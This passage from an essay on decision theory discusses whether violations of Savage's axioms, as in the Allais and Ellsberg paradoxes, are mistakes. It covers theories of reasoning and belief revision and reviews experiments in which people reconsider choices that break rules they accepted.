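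2. He looks at the ticket table and supposes that one of tickets 1 to 11 will come up. On that assumption he finds that he prefers Gamble 3, which would pay $500,000 for certain. On the assumption that another ticket comes up, he is indifferent, because both gambles pay nothing.
3. He reasons: "Assuming tickets 1 to 11, rather Gamble 3 than Gamble 4. Assuming any other ticket, just as well one as the other. Maybe it will be tickets 1 to 11. So, rather Gamble 3 than Gamble 4."
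4. He now prefers each gamble to the other. The older preference disappears.

Only the third stage is reasoning in Broome's sense. At the second stage, Savage found out that he would like the certain $500,000 by consulting his taste, not by deducing it. At the fourth, judging by another passage in his book, he noticed that a preference had gone. He writes there that when he looks at a cycle of three preferences of his own, he feels uncomfortable, much as he does about contradictory beliefs, and finds that at least one of them is "not a preference at all, at any rate ...".

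Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage escapes Broome's critique. He uses the sure-thing idea as a rule for getting from some preferences to others, and the rule seems right to him. He doesn't start from the belief that rationality requires him to obey the axiom. He also doesn't claim to have reasoned a preference away. He had some indirect control over his reactions because he chose to look at the table, just as someone on a tight budget might choose to stay out of an expensive department store.

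However, other people could follow the same steps and reach a different conclusion. Someone who would rather have a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000 than a certain $500,000 would keep Gamble 4 and give up Gamble 1. The reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the older preference is the one that disappears at the fourth stage. The new preference came from reasoning, but that doesn't make it more secure, because one of the premises was itself an immediate reaction. The old preference might also come back when the person sees the probabilities again, and Savage admitted that his still attracted him. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that he chose the new preference because he approved of the table as a way of looking at the problem, which is natural for someone whose theory describes every choice with such a table.

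This is a problem for economists who hope to correct other people's errors. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, in *Nudge*, want policies that make people better off "as judged by themselves", and much work of this kind treats inconsistent choices as the result of errors that hide consistent preferences. To correct Savage at lunch, an observer would have to find the error behind his preference for Gamble 4. Dietrich and colleagues look for one and find none. Savage had understood the prizes and the chances, his self-control had not failed, and he had made no mistake in reasoning, since he had not reasoned about the choice. He had looked at the gambles in one of two accurate ways. He could call the result an error because he identified with the other preference, but an observer can't assume that other people would do the same.

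### What reasoning can achieve

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Beyond Belief*, prove a more general result about the limits of Broome's kind of reasoning. They start with any theory that classifies sets of attitudes as rational or irrational, and define three properties.

| A person's attitudes are | if |
|---|---|
| Consistent | they are rational, or she could make them rational just by adding attitudes |
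| Complete | they are rational, or she could make them rational just by removing attitudes |
| Closed | she already holds every attitude that belongs to all the rational sets containing her present ones |

"Consistent" has a narrower meaning here than obeying a list of axioms. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, but has no view about tea and juice, violates transitivity. Her attitudes aren't closed, but they are still consistent in the narrow sense, because she can repair them by adding a preference for tea over juice.

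In the model, a person reasons by applying rules, each of which leads from certain attitudes to a further one, until the rules produce nothing new. The theorem is about what her rules can do whatever attitudes she starts with.

- Some set of rules always makes her attitudes closed, and never makes consistent attitudes inconsistent.
- No set of rules always makes her attitudes consistent, unless the theory counts every set of attitudes as consistent.
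- No set of rules always makes her attitudes complete while keeping consistent attitudes consistent. The exception is a theory that allows her to be rational with no attitudes except ones that could never conflict with others.
- No set of rules always makes her fully rational, again unless every set of attitudes counts as consistent.

The rules cannot make inconsistent preferences consistent, because they add attitudes but never remove any. The tea drinker prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. From the first two preferences she concludes that she prefers tea to juice, which contradicts the third. If she keeps going, she will conclude that she prefers every drink to every other. Her preferences will then be transitive, but they will contradict one another more than before.

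The result about completeness is less obvious. Rules that fill every gap must work even for someone who starts with no attitudes. If he has to compare law and music, the rules must give him, say, a preference for law. But a rule can respond only to attitudes he has, not to the lack of one. The same rules would therefore give him a preference for law whatever attitudes he started with, even if he already preferred music.

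Some philosophers think this notion of reasoning is too narrow. *Abstract rationality* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2022) repeats the theorem and discusses an objection by Daniel Drucker. Suppose someone believes that it is raining, and an argument convinces her that it isn't. Drucker would say that she reasoned her way out of the old belief as well as into the new one. Dietrich and colleagues prefer to separate what a person consciously controls from what happens automatically. But even if Drucker is right, the tea drinker needs an argument against a specific one of her three preferences, and the cycle does not provide that argument.

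### Choosing what to give up

The best-known formal theory of belief change, usually called AGM, includes a step for giving up beliefs. It is named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it as *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). The agent begins with a set of beliefs that contains all its own logical consequences, and then she accepts a new belief. If it contradicts the old ones, she gives up enough of them that the rest are consistent with it, adds the new belief and draws the consequences.

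For example, a man believes that the library is open every Sunday and that today is Sunday, then learns that it is closed today. In AGM, he considers the largest parts of his old beliefs that don't imply that the library is open today. Some of them keep the opening hours and others keep the day of the week. A selection function picks the best of these parts, and he keeps whatever the selected ones have in common. AGM's rules require him to accept the new belief, to give up nothing if there was no conflict, and to end up consistent unless the new belief is itself a contradiction. They don't determine whether he should doubt the opening hours or the day. Gärdenfors and Makinson later represented this choice by a ranking of beliefs according to how reluctant the agent is to lose them. The agent has to supply this ranking, because logic doesn't determine it. If he has just looked at a calendar,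 he will doubt the opening hours.

Dietrich and colleagues note in *Abstract rationality* that AGM seems to clash with Broome's account, in which reasoning removes nothing. They suggest that AGM might describe the combined result of reasoning and automatic processes, but they don't develop the idea.

AGM is also a better model of learning something new than of noticing an old conflict. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence. So if the man's beliefs already contradict each other, and he believes all their consequences, he believes everything, as does anyone else with contradictory beliefs. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson avoided this problem by using belief bases, which list the beliefs a person holds in their own right and leave out their consequences. A base can contain a contradiction without containing every sentence, and the person can then remove just enough to restore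 consistency.

In *Changes in Preference* (1995), Hansson extended the formal approach to preferences. He modelled four kinds of change: acquiring a preference, losing one, starting to consider a new option, and ceasing to consider an old one. Suppose a man ranks tea first, coffee second and juice third, and then comes to prefer juice to tea. Two new rankings keep as much as possible of the old one.

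| New ranking | What happened |
|---|---|
| Juice, tea, coffee | Juice rose to the top |
| Coffee, juice, tea | Tea fell to the bottom |

Each reverses two of his three original comparisons, so we can't choose between them by counting changes. Hansson therefore adds information about which options can change position. For example, the man may have discovered a better brand of juice, or tea may have begun to keep him awake.

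The woman with the cycle has even less to guide her, because reversing any one of her three preferences is an equally small repair. If she insists on keeping juice over tea, she is left with the two rankings in the table. To choose between them, she might consider how strong her preferences are. Say she would pay $3 to have tea instead of coffee, $2 to have coffee instead of juice, and $1 to have juice instead of tea. Then she could reverse the weakest and rank the drinks tea, coffee, juice. That seems sensible, but it requires another principle, which she may not accept if, for example, her weakest preference is the only one she has thought about carefully.

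### Coherence in the limit

AGM assumes that the agent sees every logical consequence of her beliefs. Real reasoners find conflicts gradually and miss some entirely. In *Logical Induction*, Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch and colleagues (2016) describe a process that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and becomes coherent over time without ever computing all the consequences.

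The process works like a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. Every day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. The traders are all the trading strategies a computer could run efficiently. The process sets prices so that no trader can exploit it. A trader exploits the process if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount.

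Suppose shares in a conjecture and in its negation each cost 60 cents. A trader can sell one of each for $1.20 and will owe $1 whichever is true. Setting these prices is the same mistake the man made with his rain tickets. If the prices kept returning to that level, the trader could repeat the sale and make unlimited money, so the total can be that high on only finitely many days.

The guarantees hold if the prover works from a consistent theory and eventually lists all of that theory's theorems. The probability that the process gives each statement then approaches a limit, and these limits satisfy the axioms of probability, with 1 for everything the theory proves and 0 for everything it disproves. The process also learns to recognise patterns in theorems before the prover proves them. If an efficient procedure generates a series of theorems, the probability that the process gives the nth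 theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even when the proofs are far too long to find by then.

The process does not guarantee that its probabilities will be coherent on any particular day, or that a given conflict will be gone by a set date. In the meantime, a trader can make a limited profit. Where the theory neither proves nor disproves a statement, different versions of the process can settle on different probabilities. The published algorithm is far too slow to use. The process has beliefs but no preferences, so it does not help with the drinks example. It becomes coherent because its designers made it respond to every efficient trader, and an agent not designed this way may not become coherent.

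### Can a conflict survive full understanding?

So far the agent has wanted to be consistent. Alex Worsnip argues in *Fitting Things Together* (2021) that for some combinations of attitudes, this wish is not optional. He calls a combination incoherent if part of having those attitudes is being disposed to revise at least one of them under full transparency. Under full transparency, the person knows she has each attitude and is consciously attending to it, without deceiving herself or keeping the attitudes separate in her mind. If someone claimed to believe both that the shop is open and that it is not, and felt no pull to drop either belief while thinking about both, we would doubt that she really believed both.

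A person can be disposed to revise an attitude and still not do it, just as a glass is fragile even if packing keeps it from breaking. A smoker may sincerely think that she should not have another cigarette, see the conflict clearly, and light one anyway. But she feels pressure to resolve the conflict and will probably make excuses or promise to stop tomorrow, which suggests that she has the disposition and a craving is blocking it.

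Worsnip's test also applies to an author who believes every claim in her long book but also believes that the book contains a mistake, because long books usually do. She knows that her beliefs cannot all be true, but she has no inclination to give up any of them. So her beliefs are logically inconsistent but do not count as incoherent. This result seems right, because dropping a well-supported claim at random would not improve the book.

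The test is harder to apply to preferences. It predicts Savage's discomfort about cycles, but Allais kept his answers to the gambles with complete understanding and no sign of discomfort. Since Worsnip's condition applies to anyone who has the attitudes, Allais's case is evidence that these preferences aren't incoherent in Worsnip's sense. A defender of the independence axiom could reply that Allais was disposed to revise and that his theory kept him from doing so. But unlike the smoker, Allais showed no other sign of the disposition. If we assume it whenever someone refuses to revise, no refusal could count against the claim that people correct incoherent preferences.

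The claim that people who see their incoherence are disposed to remove it also risks being circular. If "incoherent" means that anyone with those attitudes is disposed to revise them, the claim is true by definition. The definition can't settle which violations of which axioms are incoherent in this sense, so that question remains open.

### Ellsberg's colleagues

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, put this question to experts on the axioms. In one of his examples, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows.

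| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer Bet 1 to Bet 2 and Bet 4 to Bet 3, because they know the chances of winning Bets 1 and 4. These preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle, since the bets in each pair pay the same if yellow is drawn. No single probability for black can explain both preferences, because someone who goes by probabilities would prefer Bet 1 only if she thought red was more likely than black, and Bet 4 only if she thought black was more likely than red.

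Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described how his colleagues reacted. Gérard Debreu, Robert Schlaifer and Paul Samuelson obeyed the axioms, or said they would. Jacob Marschak and Norman Dalkey violated them cheerfully. Others examined their preferences, found that these conflicted with the axioms, and "sadly but persistently" followed their preferences anyway. Howard Raiffa was tempted to violate the axioms, felt guilty and went back to his analysis. Ellsberg thought the important result was that several reasonable people kept their choices after reconsidering them in light of the axioms.

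Ellsberg reported that Savage himself kept preferences that violated the sure-thing principle. Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, searched Savage's letters for a denial and did not find one. In March 1962 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti asked Savage whether he had seen Ellsberg's claim that Savage had been inconsistent. Savage replied that Ellsberg was intelligent but blind to certain aspects of the subject, and that there might be "a grain of truth" in what he was trying to say. He did not mention his own answers. His silence is weak evidence, as Zappia recognises, and the surviving letters are incomplete. But if Ellsberg's report is right, Savage corrected one violation of the sure-thing principle and kept another, so knowing and accepting the axiom did not determine how he responded to each conflict with it.

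He did not give up the axiom either. In 1963 he wrote to the economist William Fellner that a normative assumption could be "unsatisfactory without being arbitrary", and that he would be open to a better system. Neither Ellsberg nor Fellner had an alternative set of axioms to offer.

Raiffa had a powerful argument for revising these preferences. Suppose the person tosses a fair coin before she draws from the urn. On one plan, she takes Bet 1 after heads and Bet 4 after tails. On another, she takes Bet 2 after heads and Bet 3 after tails. She prefers the bet in the first plan whichever way the coin lands. Yet whatever colour she draws, each plan wins on exactly one side of the coin. Both plans therefore give her an even chance of $100, so it is hard to see how the first could be better.

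She can answer that the coin removes what she disliked about Bet 2 on its own, which is that her chance of winning depends on the unknown number of black balls. The plan containing Bet 2 gives her an even chance however many there are, so she can be indifferent between the plans and still prefer Bet 1 to Bet 2. She then has to give up the principle that a plan is better if each of its parts is better, which is much the same principle that Allais rejected.

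Ellsberg also had to answer the charge that anyone without precise probabilities is open to a Dutch book. De Finetti assumed that the highest price a person would pay for a bet is also the lowest at which she would sell it. Ellsberg saw no reason to accept this and drew on work by the statistician Cedric Smith, who allowed a gap between the two prices. In Smith's example, a man will stake $2 to win $1 if it is sunny, and $1 to win $4 if it rains. He thinks sun is between two and four times as probable as rain and need not be more precise.

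Suppose a bookmaker accepts both bets and chooses their sizes. The man stakes $2a to win $a if it is sunny, and $b to win $4b if it rains. He ends up with a − b dollars if it is sunny and 4b − 2a dollars if it rains. For him to lose either way, b would have to be larger than a but smaller than half of a, which is impossible for positive stakes. So vague beliefs don't have to lead to a certain loss, and this argument doesn't show that Ellsberg's violators are irrational.

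### Reasons to keep a violation

Someone might also keep a violation because she cares about regret. Consider three gambles that depend on a draw from three equally likely tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| B | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| C | $30 | $10 | $20 |

If she chooses A over B, she may miss out on $10, on either of two tickets, while if she chooses B, she may miss out on $20, on one ticket. If missing $20 is more than twice as bad for her as missing $10, she prefers A to B, and for the same reason B to C and C to A. In *Regret Theory* (1982), Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden defended such preferences as a reasonable response to uncertainty. Savage's axioms would make her indifferent between the three gambles, because they offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

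This defence may redescribe the options instead of justifying the conflict. If regret is part of the outcome, then A chosen over B is a different option from A chosen over C, and her preferences no longer form a cycle. If she thinks only the money should matter, then the regret is irrelevant by her own standards, and she has a reason to revise her preferences.

Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends the Allais preferences without relying on redescription. She argues that rational people can differ in how much they care about the worst that might happen, as well as in their utilities and probabilities. One way to calculate expected utility is to start with the utility of a gamble's worst outcome and add each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak applies a function to the probability before multiplying. For a cautious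 person, the function might square the probability, so a 50% chance of an improvement adds only 25% of that improvement. If $0 has a utility of 0, $500,000 has 1 and $2,500,000 has 2, Savage's gambles come out as follows.

| | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.10² × 2 | 0.0200 |

She prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as Savage did at lunch.

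Unlike someone who maximises expected utility, such a person sometimes refuses free information, which is perhaps more worrying than paying for an exchange. Suppose a friend offers to tell her, before she chooses between Gambles 1 and 2, whether the winning ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, she will compare $500,000 for sure, worth 1 to her, with a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000, worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and take the chance. If it isn't, both gambles pay the same. Listening to her friend therefore amounts to taking Gamble 2. She would rather have Gamble 1, so she would even pay a little not to be told.

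Buchak accepts that her theory has this consequence and argues that it can be rational to avoid evidence that might lead one into a worse result. Here, the evidence could lead the woman to gamble and end up with nothing. That explains her refusal, but it also means she doesn't trust the choice she would make with more information. A person could see this clearly and accept it for the sake of security, in which case her violation of independence would be intentional.

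José Luis Bermúdez goes further in *Frame It Again* (2020), arguing that a person's preferences can rationally depend on how she describes the options. His example is Agamemnon, who in Greek legend must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez thinks these preferences can still be rational, because each description brings out something that matters and a person may be unable to respond fully to both at once.

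It seems wrong to tell Agamemnon he has misunderstood something. But he must either kill his daughter or not, so he can't act on both preferences. A critic can say that he has two partial judgements, one as a commander and one as a father, and has not yet formed an overall preference. If he insists that he prefers each act to the other overall, he is in the same position as Savage before Savage's older preference disappeared, and he probably couldn't stay in it. The example is a more convincing defence of conflicting reasons than of conflicting preferences.

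He may also never form an overall preference, like the man who cannot rank law against music. Savage admitted that people feel indecision but left it out of his theory for simplicity. If the man takes the law job, his choice doesn't reveal a preference in the ordinary sense, because a slightly higher salary in law would not have settled the matter for him. This counts against the argument that every pair is ranked because he has to choose something and whatever he takes is what he prefers.

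A better objection is that he does prefer one career but has not discovered which. If so, he doesn't fully understand his own attitudes, and more reflection will sometimes settle the matter. But he may know everything relevant about both careers and still find no preference. Savage's method might not help him then, and Dietrich and colleagues leave open how Savage would have corrected a missing preference. The man could toss a coin, take the law job and be content with it without ever coming to prefer it.

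## What do people do when shown that their choices break a rule?

Most of the people whose reactions Ellsberg collected had thought about the axioms for years, but other researchers put similar conflicts to people who had not. Kenneth MacCrimmon (1968) gave participants decisions that tempted them to violate several axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. Herbert Moskowitz (1974) used problems like Allais's and showed participants discussions of both obeying and violating the independence axiom.

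In the same year, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 people to choose between gambles like Allais's, with no real money at stake. Those who violated the sure-thing principle then read a defence of it, and those who obeyed it read a defence of Allais's answers. When they chose again, violating the principle was still the most common response.

This evidence was inconclusive. A sample of 29 is small, and someone who has just heard an expert explain what is wrong with her answers may change them out of embarrassment. Even so, *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that most researchers came to think that people who violate the axioms are expressing stable preferences.

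### Accepting a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, challenged that view with an experiment on 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. The participants first decided which rules they wanted their choices to follow, then chose between gambles, and finally saw where their choices broke the rules they had accepted.

The experiment covered six axioms. Four are already familiar: transitivity, first-order stochastic dominance, independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the version of independence that concerns probabilities. The fifth, branch independence, requires that if two gambles have a part in common, replacing that part with the same thing in both does not change which gamble a person prefers. Savage's lunchtime answers break this rule too. The sixth, which Nielsen and Rehbeck call consistency, requires a person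 to choose the same way whenever the same pair of gambles comes up.

In the first stage, a participant decided whether the computer should use each rule to make a choice for her. The screen explained the rule with coloured circles standing for unknown gambles. If she accepted transitivity and the experimenters later picked that decision for payment, she would choose between A and B and between B and C. If she took A and then B, the computer would choose A over C for her. If she had declined the rule, she would choose between A and C herself. So accepting a rule she disagreed with could leave her with a gamble she didn't want.

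Some people agree with whatever an experimenter proposes, or are glad to avoid a decision. To measure this, Nielsen and Rehbeck paired each real axiom with a "control axiom" that reversed its conclusion. Under the control for transitivity, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. They also included six rules about unrelated gambles, which made the pairs harder to spot. Participants accepted the real axioms about 85% of the time (from 82% for branch independence to 90% for dominance) and the control axioms about 11% of the time.

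In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between gambles, many taken from earlier experiments in which people had violated the axioms. Accepting an axiom did not make participants more likely to follow it. Those who had accepted an axiom violated it 30% of the time, and those who had declined it violated it 24% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In the third stage, participants saw each rule they had broken next to the choices that broke it. In one example, a participant chose a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7. When the $7 option was removed, she chose the 40% chance of $6, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. The $7 option is obviously worse than the $10 option, and seeing them together may have made the $10 option look more attractive.

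The participant saw on the screen that the rule called for a different choice. She could give up the rule, change either choice, do both, or leave everything as it was. Both her original and revised answers could determine her payment. Nielsen and Rehbeck hoped she would feel less pressure to please them because the conflict was between two of her own decisions.

### Which violations people corrected

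In 468 cases, participants' choices between gambles broke a rule they had accepted. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of these cases, dropped the rule and kept their choices in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. These shares varied widely by rule.

| Axiom | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
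| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 5% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 1% |

"Other" covers people who changed both the rule and their choices, or whose new choices still broke the rule. Dominance accounts for 194 of the 468 violations, so the overall figure of 47% depends heavily on how many questions the experimenters asked about each axiom.

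Surprisingly, participants corrected their violations of dominance least often, although it was the most popular axiom and even Allais accepted it. It is hard to believe that half of them saw that one gamble was better in every respect and still wanted the other. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that dominance, independence and branch independence all involved mixtures of gambles in their experiment. This may have made it harder for people to see how their choices broke these rules.

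In 124 cases, participants also broke a reversed rule they had accepted. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 20% of these cases and dropped the rule in 35%. When people resolved a conflict in one of these two ways, they kept the rule 79% of the time if it was a real axiom and 36% of the time if it was a reversed one, so they were not just obeying any rule they were shown.

Bayle and colleagues examined 86 papers that cite the experiment and found that 55 use it to support the claim that violations are mistakes or that people are willing to correct them. They then reanalysed the data, because counting all 468 violations equally gives more weight to participants who broke many rules, and more weight to an axiom with four questions than to an axiom with one. For each person and each rule, they calculated the share of violations that the person corrected by changing their choices, and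 compared the real axioms with the reversed ones.

The overall difference remained, but when the axioms were tested separately, it held only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. Under the original method, it also held for branch independence. For some of the other axioms, there are too few data to show much. Participants corrected 79% of their consistency violations, but they broke the reversed version of that rule only seven times, so there was almost nothing to compare that rate with.

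The evidence on independence is better, because Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a further experiment on it with 500 people online. More of them accepted independence (75%) than its opposite (25%). But when shown that their choices broke a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit it in 31% of cases, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. So they don't seem to have revised because of any particular appeal of independence.

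Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, testing only the irrelevant alternatives axiom. On average, people who had accepted and broken the axiom corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. This confirms that people favour the real axiom, but both rates were lower than in the original laboratory experiment, where the same calculation gives 71% and 17%. People left most of the online violations uncorrected, even though this axiom is one of the two with the strongest support in the reanalysis.

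Inattention probably explains part of the drop. In the new experiment, 51% of participants accepted the reversed rule, which says that if you pick an option out of three, you should reject it when choosing between it and just one of the others. It is unlikely that half of the participants thought this over and agreed. People who accept a rule without understanding it can't recognise that they have broken it.

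Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may leave violations of independence uncorrected either because they reject the axiom or because it is too complicated for them to see the violation. In the first case the violation is intentional, but in the second it may be a mistake that a better explanation would remove. Someone who leaves her choices unchanged could be doing so for either reason. B in Gilboa's example, for instance, had not followed the theorist's explanation.

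The gambles used also matter. Bayle and colleagues note that in two of the three transitivity problems, one option was clearly better than the others in both its average payoff and its worst outcome. Anyone who chose in a cycle there had probably made a mistake that was easy to admit. The high rate of correction for transitivity might not hold for a cycle like the tea drinker's, in which there is some reason for each preference.

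### Does asking about a conflict cause the revision?

A participant asked "would you like to change this?" may guess that she is supposed to say yes. This is a demand effect, a change in answers caused by guessing what the experimenter wants. The reversed axioms deal with one form of it. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball dealt with another in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020) by also asking people about choices that were already consistent.

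They asked 596 students at Cornell University to imagine investing for retirement. No real money depended on the answers. Each student made what was essentially the same set of decisions in seven formats. For example, one screen showed an investment as a 50% chance of reaching a second 50% chance, and another showed it as a 25% chance. In one comparison of this kind, 26.1% of students chose differently in the two formats. (This figure and the ones below are for the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later.)

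The researchers then showed a student two of her earlier choices and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both or whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. If she thought the choices should match, she could settle on either option. She could also change her mind and keep both answers, or reverse both.

About half of the pairs each student saw were placebos, in which the student's choices already matched. Students revised 46.0% of their inconsistent choices and only 1.9% of the consistent ones. If simply being asked had made students change their answers, they would have revised the consistent ones more often.

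The placebo does not rule out every demand effect. On the inconsistent screens, the student read that she had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another, while on the placebo screens she read that she had made the same choice in both. A student who wanted to please the researchers could therefore tell which choices to change. But the researchers never stated an axiom or argued for one, so she had less to defer to.

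They also made the conflicts easy to see by dividing independence into six small steps. One step is that it shouldn't matter whether a gamble appears in two stages or one, and another is that a choice shouldn't depend on alternatives no longer available. Across the six steps, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4% by the end of the second session. Random answers would have produced about 50%. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants, who saw independence as a single rule about mixtures, changed their choices to follow it in only about a third of cases. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that people often fail to correct independence violations because they don't notice them.

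Intransitive choices fell even further, from 38.1% of those possible to 5.3%, probably in part because of how students repaired them. When a student's choices formed a cycle, the researchers told her that they couldn't work out how to rank her options and invited her to number them from best to worst. A numbered list can't contain a cycle, so everyone who filled it in became transitive, at least for the moment. Students could tick a box to refuse, but the low final figure suggests that few did. However, someone might fill in the numbers without thinking that her earlier choices were wrong, or even when she can't rank the options.

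Students became no more consistent on one of the six steps, which Benjamin and colleagues call the irrelevance of background counterfactuals, even after several chances to reconsider. In one version, a student imagines being 50 and choosing between $150,000 a year in retirement for certain and an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. One screen shows only this choice. Another adds, in grey, the investments she could have made earlier and the outcomes that chance has already ruled out, with instructions explaining that none of these can happen now. According to the axiom, the grey parts should make no difference, but some students chose differently when they saw them.

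Benjamin and colleagues connect this exception with regret, or with a habit of judging an outcome against what might have been. The exception is better evidence of intentional violation than most, because the same students were correcting other conflicts in the same sessions, so they evidently knew how to make two answers match and were willing to do it. They also seem to be letting possibilities that are no longer open affect a present choice, as Gustafsson accuses Allais's defenders of doing.

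Another way to reduce demand effects is to let people revise their choices without pointing out any conflict. Breig and Feldman (2024) did this in *Revealing risky mistakes through revisions*, where people divided a budget between risky payoffs. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) review such experiments in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* and conclude that reconsidering tends to bring choices closer to expected utility theory. This suggests that at least some violations are errors people can fix without being taught an axiom. However, as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, a participant who never hears of the rule may simply have answered differently the second time. Her revision doesn't show that she noticed a conflict and wanted to remove it.

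### When people hear an argument for the violation

Nielsen and Rehbeck and Benjamin and colleagues did not give participants a reason to keep a violation. Slovic and Tversky did give a reason to violate the axiom, at least to the people who had obeyed it. Humphrey and Kruse repeated Slovic and Tversky's design in 2024 with 147 people and real payments. Bayle and colleagues contrast Humphrey and Kruse's results with Nielsen and Rehbeck's.

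The participants chose between gambles in 30 problems, two of which tested the sure-thing principle. In each of those two, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever gamble a person chose. Each participant then saw her two answers with an argument for the position she had not taken, and made both choices again.

| | Obeyed the principle afterwards | Violated it afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
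| Obeyed it at first | 54 | 33 | 87 |
| Violated it at first | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| Total | 86 | 61 | 147 |

After the arguments, 65 participants (44%) switched between following the principle and violating it. Almost equal numbers switched in each direction, so the share who violated it was about 41% both before and after.

The violations also became more systematic. People can break the principle in Allais's way, by taking the safer gamble in the first problem and the riskier one in the second, or in the reverse way. Allais's reasoning about certainty supports only his pattern, and Humphrey and Kruse know of no argument for the reverse. At first the two patterns were about equally common. Afterwards, 50 people chose Allais's pattern and only 11 chose the reverse. Those who had violated the principle for no obvious reason tended to correct themselves, while 31 people who had obeyed it adopted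 Allais's answers after reading the case for them.

This makes it harder to say whether violations of an axiom are mistakes, because two people can break the same axiom and only one of them may want to change their choices. It also shows that people can obey an axiom without accepting it, as the 31 people who moved to Allais's answers had done with the sure-thing principle.

Participants may have switched only because they felt they were being told to. Humphrey and Kruse point out that the arguments were not equally effective, since 53% of those who read the case for the principle switched to obeying it, while 36% of those who read the case for Allais's answers adopted them. If people were only following instructions, one might expect the two rates to be equal. But each argument went to people whose choices had gone against it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, including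 how easily they gave in. A separate comparison by Kruse is better evidence against this explanation, because participants who saw both arguments switched at about the same rate as those who saw only the opposing one.

Alternatively, many of the switchers may have had no firm preference to begin with. A person who can be talked out of either answer may find the gambles hard to rank and go with whichever argument she reads last. The experiment can't test this, because nobody who switched was then shown the argument for switching back.

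Humphrey and Kruse followed up in 2025 with *The normative force of Savage's axiom and the Allais paradoxes*. Bayle and colleagues describe the two studies as large replications and extensions of Slovic and Tversky's finding that people kept violating independence after hearing arguments for it. Herweg and colleagues add that participants often seemed to consider their choices reasonable in the situation.

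### How many violations are intentional?

Herweg and colleagues used Nielsen and Rehbeck's three stages but changed the parts that critics thought favoured the axioms. They left out the reversed rules, because an absurd rule can make a normal one look better. They called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a rule. In the last stage, every participant reviewed all her choices about an axiom together, whether or not she had accepted the axiom or broken it. She could also change choices that already followed the axiom, which provided a form of placebo.

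The main results come from 237 people at the University of Bonn, who considered the axioms of dominance, transitivity, branch independence and consistency. Participants accepted an axiom 61% of the time. Dominance was accepted 83% of the time, about the same as in Ohio, but branch independence was accepted only 40% of the time, compared with 82% in Ohio.

The gambles also gave people a reason to break the axioms. In this example, each column is a range of lottery tickets, with its probability at the top.

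| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Gambles A and B each have a 20% chance of paying €30. A has a 42% chance of paying €9 and a 38% chance of paying nothing, while B has a 38% chance of paying €9 and a 42% chance of paying nothing. A is therefore slightly better by first-order stochastic dominance. But if certain tickets are drawn, someone who chose A gets nothing and knows that B would have paid €30. A person who hates that kind of regret might choose B. Participants faced two problems of this type, and 52% chose the dominated gamble in at least one of them.

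Herweg and colleagues showed the same gambles to another 112 people without the ticket ranges, listing each gamble's prizes in order of size. None of them chose a dominated gamble. People who chose one when they saw the ticket ranges may have made a mistake that the plain list prevents. But the list also leaves out what the other gamble would have paid on the same ticket, which is what a regretful person cares about. As with Savage's table, both layouts are accurate, and each makes a different comparison easy.

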